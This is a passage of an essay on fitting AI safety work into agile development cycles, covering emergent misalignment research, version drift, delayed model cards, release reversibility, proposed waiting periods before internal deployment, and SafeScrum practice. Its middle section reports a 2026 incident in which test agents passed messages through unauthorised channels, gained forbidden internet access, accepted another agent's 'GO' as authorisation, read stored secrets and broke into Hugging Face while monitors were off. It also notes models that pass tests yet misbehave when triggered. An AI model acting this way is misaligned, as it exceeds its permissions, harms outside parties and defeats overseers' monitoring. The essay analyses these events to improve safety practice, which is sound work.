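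In their control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Because the insecure code was identical, Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent its training examples imply. They obtained a similar effect by training on number sequences from a model that had been instructed to be evil, after removing those instructions from the data. A reviewer might notice how often 666 appeared in the data but would be unlikely to expect it to affect the model's advice on unrelated subjects such as marriage.

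Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict this either, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. The paper's explanation is that being harmful in general is a more stable and efficient solution for a model than being harmful in only one area. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of internal activity patterns that may explain how this happens. The patterns exist before fine-tuning, and four unrelated kinds of bad data all draw on them. Suppressing them during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model raised it to as much as 45.4%. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the problem worse. That is worrying for a company in which many teams contribute data, because each team might see only a small flaw in its own part.

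The effect may be less robust than it appears from these numbers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers later found that much of this came from differences in response length. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure. It also makes release reviews harder, because if response length can alter the outcome, a team is even less likely to predict it from the purpose of the change.

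These experiments also used deliberately bad data. Betley and colleagues cite research in which at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure to produce the effect, so a few bad examples in a large, sound dataset may do little. But companies can encounter the effect in other ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have found it after models learned to exploit loopholes in how their work was scored, including in the reinforcement learning of production models.

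Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on thirteen harmful datasets, using 3,202 test items that covered eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so one alignment score per release would hide much of what changed. They also warn that some remedies only conceal the problem. As the title of *Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests, a treated model can pass the standard tests and still misbehave when something in the conversation triggers it.

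A team adding a coding feature would naturally test the code. To catch emergent misalignment, someone must also ask the model about subjects unrelated to the feature, and repeat those questions after every round of training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly, which may help in choosing what to ask.

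### Drift between versions

Repeated tests can miss a gradual decline if a company compares each version only with the one before. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 90% of a set of difficult questions, and an alarm goes off if an update lowers the score by more than 2 points. If six updates in a row each lower it by 1.5 points, the score falls to 81% without setting off the alarm. If the company had compared each update with the original version, the alarm would have gone off at the second update, when the total loss reached 3 points.

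Lowering the threshold to 1 point would cause constant false alarms, and people would learn to ignore them. With 1,000 separate questions for each version and scores near 90%, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 1.3 points between two equally good versions. A loss of 9 points is far too large to be due to chance.

Statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where they call it bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure of accuracy by 2.5 points and raised another by 1.25, and the two measures swapped roles with each update. Every update looked like a reasonable trade, but each pair of updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. A rule that compared each version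 only with the last approved one let the software deteriorate.

Comparing every update with the first version allows a product that has improved a great deal to lose all its gains, as long as it doesn't fall below where it started. In a second simulation, where quality first rose and then went up and down, this rule did about as badly as approving every update. Feng and colleagues recommend comparing each update with every version approved so far, which controlled the decline in both simulations. But in the second simulation, comparison with the latest version gave the best average performance, because it approved good updates more readily.

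OpenAI's releases show that the assessment of a new model depends heavily on which earlier version it is compared with. The company reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health than the version from October 2025 but better than the one from August. The baseline also matters in the rollback from HH to GG, because GG, the version then in use, already flattered people. A test that checked only whether HH was much worse than GG would not have counted GG's flattery as a problem.

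A fixed baseline works only if the company keeps the same questions and scores them the same way. Developers often want to replace old tests as models improve or learn to recognise the tests. They can keep the comparison by running the new test on the old versions too.

### What only real use can reveal

The main reply in favour of iteration is that no amount of testing can anticipate everything people will do with a model. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says that its evaluations will not catch everything and that real use helps it notice subtle problems such as changes in tone.

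A small test can easily miss a rare problem. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a company chose 100 testers at random from its users, there would be a 93% chance that none of them belonged to this group. With 1,000 testers, the chance would still be about 50%. Among 800 million weekly users, the same share comes to 560,000 people. Volunteers for an early test may be less representative than a random sample, because enthusiasts are more likely to sign up.

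Iteration also worked in April 2025, in the literal sense that users noticed within hours what the evaluations and A/B tests had missed, and the company withdrew the update within days. A developer that waited for perfect tests might have taken much longer to learn how people were using ChatGPT for personal advice.

But the A/B tests also involved real users, and those users liked HH. The thumbs-up ratings came from real use too, and they helped cause the problem. A company therefore learns from exposure to real users only if it measures the right thing, and people who are being flattered may not know that anything is wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH can't have caused most of these cases, because it was available for only a few days. At the time,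 OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it couldn't see how often these crises were happening.

Learning from deployment works best for harms that people notice quickly and can report, that do little damage before the company responds, and that end with a rollback. A strange tone or a broken function meets these conditions, but emotional dependence doesn't, because it develops slowly and can look like satisfaction. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. That doesn't prove that heavy use caused their problems, but a company that measures success by daily visits would count these users among its greatest successes.

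The argument fails for harms that a rollback can't undo, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. For slow harms, a company can still learn from deployment if it decides before the launch which signs of harm to measure, follows the same users for months, and compares them with people who kept the earlier version. It also needs to limit how many people are exposed while it waits for the results, because any harm falls on them.

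## Deadlines and the postponement of safety questions

Deferral means moving an open safety question to a later cycle while work or release goes ahead. A company that releases a model and then watches how it affects people has deferred a safety question. The Munich group accepts deferral if the team does it deliberately, because at the end of a sprint the team must either settle a question or carry it into the next sprint.

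Postponing a safety question is often harmless. Suppose the clinic's team can't agree whether text reminders should name the doctor, since the name might reveal the patient's illness. The team sends reminders without the name for two weeks and leaves the question for the next planning meeting. The deferral is safe because no serious harm can occur before the next review, the team can undo its decision, and a named person (here the product owner) must return to the question.

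If the team puts off fixing the app's 72-hour delay in deleting data, a user's violent partner may read about a deleted appointment before the sprint ends, and no later fix can undo that.

The conditions also depend on one another. If nobody has to return to a question, there is no next review, and the harm has unlimited time to occur. Suppose that in each sprint an open question has a 30% chance of being scheduled ahead of new features. It will wait about 3.3 sprints on average (1/0.3), so a team that accepted a risk for one two-week sprint will carry it for an average of nearly seven weeks. About 12% of such questions will still be open after six sprints (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

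### Documents that come late or not at all

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has returned to a safety question it put off, though they can see when it publishes a model card or system card, which describes a model's tests and their results.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The company told TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety and would publish the card once the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that the card left out much of what they needed to judge the risks.

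Google did come back to the question. But it had tied the document to the label "experimental", which it could keep or remove, rather than to the number of people using the model. A company that does this can postpone a document for a long time.

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it offered to developers in April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so wouldn't get a separate card. Documenting every minor version takes time, so the decision has some logic, but it treats capability as the only measure of risk. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, training on insecure code had a much stronger effect on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o. This shows that a model behind the frontier can differ from its predecessor in ways that customers would want to know about, though it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was dangerous as released.

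Developers now publish much more. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) singles out this remark as showing the limit of such documents.

Some information also comes out long after the event. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary procedure for disclosing misalignment, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. This is an improvement because it can cover behaviour that no release document would mention, but because the procedure is voluntary, the company can still put off an awkward report. According to Quartz, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the law should require frontier developers to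 test their models, publish summaries and have an independent evaluator review the findings.

### What a company can take back

Whether a company can undo a release depends mostly on who holds the model's weights (its trained parameters). If the company hosts the model, users never receive the weights, so the company can replace the model for everyone, as OpenAI did when it rolled back the GPT-4o update.

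In a more recent case, someone apparently bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 shortly after its release, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Such an order makes sense only for a hosted model, since people abroad would have had their own copies if Anthropic had published the weights.

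| Step | What the company can undo | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting a model | Public access to it | Harm to users, and the text and code it has already produced |
| Publishing weights | Its own download page | Other people's copies, including altered ones |
| Using a model internally | Staff access to it | Effects on later models that it helped to build |
| Training and testing a model | The run itself | Anything the model did outside its test environment |

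Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it without asking permission, and lets customers keep using it if the developer stops offering it. A developer can still get most of these advantages by hosting the model for some months before publishing the weights. It can't publish the weights first and later restrict the model to hosted access. A team that publishes weights at the end of a sprint with a serious safety question still open has in effect answered the question, even if the backlog lists it as unresolved.

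Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly because someone who steals a hosted model's weights can publish them. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment.

Withdrawing a hosted model may also help for only a limited time. After its own models broke into other companies' systems, OpenAI warned that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities.

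### Harm before release

Reviews before release come too late for harm that happens during training or internal use. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that internal use could pose unacceptable risks, both from people misusing a model and from the model's own misaligned behaviour. METR added that even storing a powerful model could be too dangerous if someone might steal it.

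In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test to find out what they could do. A research model that the company didn't intend to release was responsible for most of the activity, so even a perfect review before public release would have missed it.

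OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. The alert on 27 June comes from the company's technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a message for other agents through an unauthorised channel | None |
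| Late May | An internal team saw such messages and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp the significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity caused an outage of an internal service | The security team repaired the service, and testing resumed |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtained Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems | None |
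| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its models.

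The alert that led to the investigation came 68 days after the first message, or nearly five two-week sprints later. An internal team saw part of the problem at least seven weeks before the investigation, and on-call staff looked at another part three weeks before. Each time the work continued, and apparently nobody was responsible for finding out what the messages meant. This fits Gogoll's account of dispersed knowledge well, since the people who decided to resume testing in July did not know what another team had seen in May.

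A review every two weeks from 12 May would have provided four chances to ask about the messages before 19 July, but it would have been far too slow for the break-in itself. Testing had resumed by 8 July, and three days later the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says that its customers' data was not affected.

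Removing safeguards makes sense for a test like this, because a model that keeps refusing to hack won't show how well it can. But it makes the safeguards around the model more important, and OpenAI wasn't running its usual monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be a little optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from the same incident. In October 2026, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the red-teaming began. OpenAI says that it had monitored many of its frontier training runs before the incident. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model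 is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident.

Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing, when they too were running without the safety monitoring used on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that published evaluations may not have reflected how the companies used their models. A model could pass its tests with all safeguards on and then be used inside the company for weeks with some of them off.

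### When the time runs out

One of OpenAI's changes after the incident is that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the usual effect of a deadline, which is that training already under way continues when a planning meeting runs out of time.

This seems to be the best feature of OpenAI's response. Nobody has to win an argument under time pressure, and a false alarm usually causes a short interruption. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Naming a person matters most for the restart, because a team under pressure is most likely at that point to mistake a repair for an explanation of the problem. On 8 July, OpenAI had repaired the service but hadn't understood why the agents were misusing it.

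The agents' records show that one agent noted in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now building training environments to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

A 30-minute rule can't settle questions that take longer to answer, such as whether staff should use a new model at all. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. This at least gives the company a chance to ask whether staff should use the model before they depend on it.

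### Less time for testing

Deadlines also limit how much developers can learn about a model before releasing it. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful.

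In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months previously. One person who tested GPT-4 before its 2023 launch said that testers had six months and found some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

Development has since sped up further. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, and that risk prevention needed time to keep up. The economist Samuel Hammond, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, estimated that a jump like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 takes three to six months. He also extended the trend in release dates and got about one new frontier model a day by January 2027, though he doubted that such a pace would make sense. In early December 2026, public releases were still far less frequent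 than that.

Hammond argues, more usefully, that slow human work used to leave gaps between models, when researchers could study what a new model did and develop better tests. Nobody had planned these gaps as a safety measure, so nobody was responsible for keeping them when the work sped up.

Developers reply that testing has become faster too. OpenAI told the Financial Times in 2025 that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. They are partly right, because a company can automatically put thousands of questions to a model overnight and repeat the tests on every checkpoint. The final days before launch also matter less if testing has continued throughout development. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes standard tests, adversarial audits, simulated deployment, and monitoring during training and internal deployment.

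Automation speeds up only part of a safety evaluation. Suppose a full evaluation takes 60 days: 40 for computers to run the tests and 20 for people to design them and interpret the results. If the computers become ten times faster, the total falls to 24 days. If they become a hundred times faster, it is still more than 20. A company that allows one week therefore cuts the time for human work by about two thirds, however good its automated tests are.

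Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 shows why people need that time. Hvylya, retelling an investigation by TIME, describes how members of Anthropic's red team, which looks for dangerous uses of a model, spent hours in a hotel room studying worrying results from a bioweapons-related test. They still weren't sure whether the model was safe, and the company held it back for ten days. More automated tests might have produced more results, but someone would still have had to interpret them. Ten days was also a short delay for a question about bioweapons.

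Some behaviour also takes time to develop. In the July incident, agents first obtained unauthorised internet access two weeks after the first message. A two-week test that started with that message would have ended on the day the problem became serious, more than six weeks before the break-in. Running more agents at once might have revealed the problem sooner, but companies can't count on that for behaviour that depends on long tasks or accumulated memory.

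### A minimum wait before internal use

In November 2026 several people proposed a minimum waiting period before a company may use a new model for certain purposes. A team would then gain nothing by finishing its review early. Scrum's timebox, by contrast, limits how long a discussion may take.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the most detailed version. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The required wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. The rule would apply to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific emergency.

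Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking the next round of training as well, but expects that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate and could produce a larger jump once training resumed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. He suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Häggström (2026) reproduces its wording in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

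Amodei's wording seems to let staff use the new model immediately for other work, including safety research. That makes the wait less disruptive, but it also makes compliance harder to check. If an engineer uses the model to speed up a program that prepares training data, it may be unclear whether this counts as improving future models. annawang's rule is easier to audit because it forbids everything except safety testing.

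annawang's rule could have an awkward side effect, though. A developer that finds a flaw on the ninth day and fixes it has produced new weights, and if these need a new wait, it has a reason to leave the flaw alone. annawang leaves room for starting the clock with a sufficiently similar earlier checkpoint, which would help. But someone would then have to decide what "similar" means, and small changes in training can have broad effects.

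#### How much time it would buy

The effect of a fixed wait depends on how often new models appear. Suppose a company produces a better model every 90 days. Its researchers would be one model behind two thirds of the time with a 60-day wait, and about a sixth of the time with a 14-day wait. If a new model arrived every 30 days, a 60-day wait would always keep them two models behind. The rule therefore has more effect as progress speeds up, which is when its supporters most want it to.

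A waiting period would still delay AI progress less than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

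These estimates use the same group's forecasting model, so they aren't independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. But they are far below the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Häggström finds 14 days absurdly short. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude remain before the decisive one, the 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

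elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare waiting periods with a limit on the share of computing power that a company may spend on making models more capable. They judge the limit about as good or slightly better, because it slows work immediately, and would ideally combine the two. Delay isn't the only purpose of a wait, however. Two months of testing before a model helps to build its successor could be worthwhile even if the successor arrived on the same date.

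#### What it would cost

A company that delays a new model goes without its improvements over the previous one until the delay ends. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that AI models write 80% of the code Anthropic generates, but its engineers wouldn't have to write that code by hand during a delay because they could keep using the older model. Even a small difference between models can matter among competitors, though. Lotz reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law requiring a delay would hold back all US developers, but not those in other countries.

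Critics of secrecy want to restrict how developers use models before releasing them. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes requiring at least 90 days of public use before a model can help build its successor. Brinton (2026) makes a similar proposal in *If it's not safe for the public* and points out that for much of 2026 Anthropic's employees had better models than the public did. AdamYedidia (2026) summarises the reasoning in *Dwarkesh on public model release*: releasing a model is less risky than letting it build the next one, so a company that thinks a model is too risky to release shouldn't use it to build another.

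Patel's rule would expose far more problems than a few dozen testers could, and it would stop companies from pulling ahead in secret. *Beware delaying public deployment* likewise warns against holding back only the public release while development and internal use continue. But the two risks differ in kind as well as size, because a public release gives criminals access to a model, while internal research gives a possibly misaligned model access to the company's most sensitive work. A model that can help build a biological weapon might be too dangerous for the public and still fairly safe in the hands of a few researchers. The rule would create pressure to release it anyway, which would expose the public to the risk of testing it.

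None of these waiting periods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The agents began exchanging messages during training and broke into Hugging Face during a test, and annawang's rule expressly allows both training and testing. Amodei's would restrict only research aimed at improving future models. Training and testing need secure environments, monitors that are switched on, and someone who can stop a run at night.

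A waiting period is more useful for the later decision about whether to let a new model work on the next one. Even there, time alone doesn't make people deliberate. If Anthropic starts using each model on the fifteenth day whatever its testers have found, the wait will be a formality. The company could avoid this by deciding in advance which findings would extend the 14 days, and by reporting after each wait whether any occurred.

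## Agile development under safety regulation

Companies that make aircraft, trains or medical devices often have to show that a product is safe before anyone may use it, so a deadline alone can't settle a safety question. The Munich group conceded that agile methods are harder to use where the law demands detailed documentation. But some of these companies have adopted sprints, and their experience gives a better idea of which safety work fits into a short cycle.

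### Hazard analysis and the safety case

Feakins and colleagues, following an international standard, define a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the clinic's booking app, the 72-hour delay in deleting data is a hazard, and a violent partner reading a deleted appointment is a hazardous event.

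Hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards and the ways they could lead to harm. Engineers first try to remove each hazard, for example by deleting data immediately. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and a named person or organisation has to accept the remaining risk. In Britain, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it further would take effort grossly out of proportion to the gain.

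Engineers then use the results in the safety case, their structured argument that the system is safe enough. The safety case must also explain why the results support that conclusion. Feakins and colleagues criticise one safety case template for AI systems because it puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. If a model fails to write a working attack in a test, someone still has to argue that the test was hard enough and that the model performed as well as it could.

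### SafeScrum's division of labour

SafeScrum, designed by Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen, is a version of Scrum for software that must meet IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. *The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software* (2012) calls the main idea "separation of concerns". Before the first sprint, specialists define the system's scope, analyse its hazards and write the overall safety requirements. The developers then build the software in sprints. High-level planning, system design and decisions about new safety requirements stay outside the sprints.

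Suppose a team is building a fire alarm for a hospital. Outside the sprints, safety engineers decide that a broken sensor must trigger a warning within ten seconds. During a sprint, the developers write and test the code that sends the warning. They can choose how the code works, but they can't extend the ten-second limit.

The team keeps safety requirements in a separate backlog, because they usually change much less than other requirements. Cross-references between the two backlogs show which safety requirements a new feature could affect. At the end of each sprint, the team checks the increment against both kinds of requirement, and an independent safety validator may take part. A final validation covers the whole system after the last sprint.

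Stålhane and colleagues compared Scrum with 372 items in the software part of IEC 61508 and at first had doubts about 49. After moving most of the planning and other system-level work outside Scrum, they still had doubts about 15, seven of which concerned documentation and proof of compliance. Scrum therefore fits the standard partly because much of the safety work happens outside Scrum. Three experts made this comparison on paper, without running a trial.

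*SafeScrum*, a short history of the method by SINTEF, the research institute that helped develop it, says that certification bodies agreed in 2015 to accept the approach. It also reports that some manufacturers finished the safety case up to six months after writing the last code. Six months is thirteen two-week sprints, and a weakness in the argument found that late would be expensive to fix. The method's designers responded with a way to develop the safety case from the first day of a project.

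### Hazard analysis inside the sprint

A variant called S-Scrum brings more of the hazard analysis into the sprint. It uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the engineer Nancy Leveson's method for finding failures of control as well as broken parts. Analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give each command in a system, withhold it or give it at the wrong time. An electronic door that works as designed can still be dangerous if it stays locked during a fire. STPA can start from a rough design, so it suits a product that is still changing.

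In *An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems* (2017), Wang, Ramadani and Wagner tried S-Scrum in a student project at the University of Stuttgart. Over a year, fourteen students worked in three-week sprints to build a smart home, which included a smoke alarm, an automatic door and a parking system. The first five sprints used ordinary Scrum without safety analysis. In each of the next two, a safety expert carried out STPA twice.

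| | Sprint 6 | Sprint 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found | 6 | 10 |
| Hazards mitigated | 3 | 6 |
| Safety requirements found | 15 | 24 |
| Safety requirements accepted | 14 | 23 |
| Safety requirements rejected | 1 | 1 |

In sprint 6, the project accepted 93% of the safety requirements but mitigated only half of the hazards. A company that reported only the first figure would seem to have almost finished. The project rejected two requirements, both because of hardware limits, which a software team can't change in a sprint.

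The main problem was that nobody was available to make safety decisions. The safety expert, a researcher who was also the product owner, worked in a different room and at irregular hours. Some developers thought functional requirements mattered more than safety requirements, and nobody could settle the conflict in time. Design and testing sometimes had to start before the safety requirements were ready. This happened even though the project had a safety role, a safety backlog and a recognised method.

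Wang and colleagues then put an internal safety expert in the development team and kept an external one to deal with other stakeholders. The two experts met weekly and went through both backlogs with the product owner before each sprint planning meeting. The project rejected no safety requirements in sprint 10 and two in sprint 11. Sprint 10 produced fewer safety requirements than sprint 7 because the new expert was still learning STPA and the team completed it only once, but the number rose again in sprint 11.

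Wang and colleagues conclude that the changes improved safety, but their figures can't really show this. The number of hazards a team finds depends on how hard it looks and how much it has built. The study had no comparison team and only two sprints of safety data for each version, and one of the researchers helped run the process under evaluation. The study is more useful as an account of what can go wrong.

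### Evidence from regulated industries

The wider research is limited. *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development* (Kasauli, Knauss and colleagues, 2018) found 34 relevant papers among 1,986 search results, published between 2006 and 2017. Seven were workshop papers, and most of the journal and conference papers were quite short. Five papers mentioned lower costs as a benefit, four mentioned better quality, and three mentioned a better safety culture. Nine mentioned the heavy demand for documentation as a problem, and nine mentioned the difficulty of planning enough in advance.

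These figures show how many papers mention an effect and don't measure its size. The papers aren't fully independent either. The Stuttgart study is one of the 34, and at least three others were co-written by a designer of SafeScrum. Kasauli and colleagues also point out that many safety standards forbid one person from both creating and reviewing a piece of work, which conflicts with agile teams' preference for sharing tasks.

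*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) comes from a company that makes flight-control software. It describes how the company used Scrum to build autopilot functions under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. The software was at Level A, the strictest level, because a failure could destroy the aircraft. The company replaced the single product owner that Scrum requires with two systems engineers and a pilot, which removes the single point of failure that worried Gogoll. It also kept testing and quality assurance independent of the developers.

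The certification authority monitored the company more closely in response to the new method. It normally reviewed the company's documents remotely three times and visited once, at the end. For this project it required four visits, two of them after about half of the sprints. Final certification and flight testing were still tied to the finished release. *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations* (2025) proposes generating certification documents automatically in every iteration. An authority would then get evidence sooner but would still have to decide when to review it.

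Umer compares the autopilot project with an earlier one at the same company, a collision-avoidance system built without Scrum. Umer's main result is that Scrum reduced the effort per requirement by 76%, but the Scrum team had split its work into 74 requirements and the other team into only 22. The totals below are Umer's averages multiplied by the number of requirements.

| | Scrum project | Earlier project | Difference |
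|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per requirement | 17 hours | 72 hours | −76% |
| Total effort | 1,258 hours | 1,584 hours | −21% |
| Defects per requirement | 0.25 | 0.55 | −55% |
| Total defects found in testing | about 18 | about 12 | about +50% |
| Average time to detect a defect | 6 days | 24 days | −75% |

The Scrum project also started with more system requirements, 18 against 12, and the two projects had almost the same number of defects per requirement. The effort figures are hard to believe. A total of 1,258 hours for 28 people over seven months is about 45 hours each, so either most of the staff spent little time on the project or the total leaves out much of their work.

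The time to detect a defect is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how finely a team splits its requirements. Faster detection is also plausible, since a team that tests every month should find mistakes sooner than one that tests mainly at the end. But in a survey after the project, 70% of the staff said they were duplicating verification work from sprint to sprint.

Umer reports similar experiences in other industries. Railway developers have built up safety cases in steps, researchers have designed a process for medical software that combines short iterations with the verification stages of a traditional plan-driven method, and a company in the pharmaceutical sector has used Scrum under strict quality rules. Umer finds that most of this research is conceptual or limited to single cases.

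### Microsoft's three tiers

Microsoft had to fit a security process designed for release cycles of two or three years into sprints of a few weeks. Its *SDL-Agile Requirements* sorts the security tasks by how often a team must do them.

Microsoft sorts its security duties for agile teams into three groups. The first group applies in every sprint, and a team can't release its software without completing these duties. They include running automated analysis tools and using only strong encryption in new code. Microsoft divides the second group into three "buckets" (verification, design review and planning). The team must complete at least one duty of its choice from each bucket per sprint, and can't leave any undone for more than six months. The team completes the third group once per project, within a grace period of a month to a year. Microsoft's *Appendix R* lists these duties, which include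 setting up a plan for responding to security problems and naming the team's security expert.

This is a sensible system, though Microsoft acknowledges that it lets some releases go out without some of the checks. With two-week sprints, a flaw that appears just after a privacy review could be in thirteen releases before the next review. A team with sixty-day sprints, by contrast, finishes only about three sprints in six months, so one duty per sprint isn't enough to complete even a bucket of four.

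Microsoft's *Appendix T* says the process should not significantly slow the delivery of features. In keeping with this, Microsoft's *Applying SDL Tasks to Sprints* requires threat modelling, a search for ways someone could attack the software, only for what is new or changed in the current sprint. That works if the rest of the product stays the same, but it would be dangerous for a trained model, because fine-tuning on one task can change how the model behaves on others.

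#### Six duties of a frontier developer

The table below applies the same three tiers to a frontier developer, treating each round of post-training as a sprint. It is an illustration and does not describe any company's policy.

| Duty | How often | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test the whole model, including behaviour that nobody meant to change | Every round | Any training can affect all its uses |
| Check that monitors and test environments work before a run starts | Every round | A model can cause harm before release |
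| Have outside experts study one area of risk in depth | Rotated | A thorough study may take longer than a round |
| Practise stopping a run and responding to an incident | Rotated | People forget procedures they never use |
| Decide what to leave out of the pretraining data | Once per base model | Changing it later means training again |
| Name the people who can stop a run and approve a restart | Once, then after staff changes | Someone must have this authority from the start |

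The rotated studies are the weakest part. At the pace of OpenAI's GPT-4o updates, about one every ten weeks, a company that studied one of six areas per update would need more than a year to cover them all, and each update in the meantime could make the model worse in the other five. The company should therefore run a quick test in every area with each update and bring an in-depth study forward if the results change. Safety frameworks instead tie some of these duties to what a model can do.

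Microsoft's grace periods don't suit the last two duties. A software team can reasonably choose its security expert a month into a project, but an AI developer can't choose its pretraining data after pretraining, or wait until an incident to decide who can stop a run.

### What does not carry over

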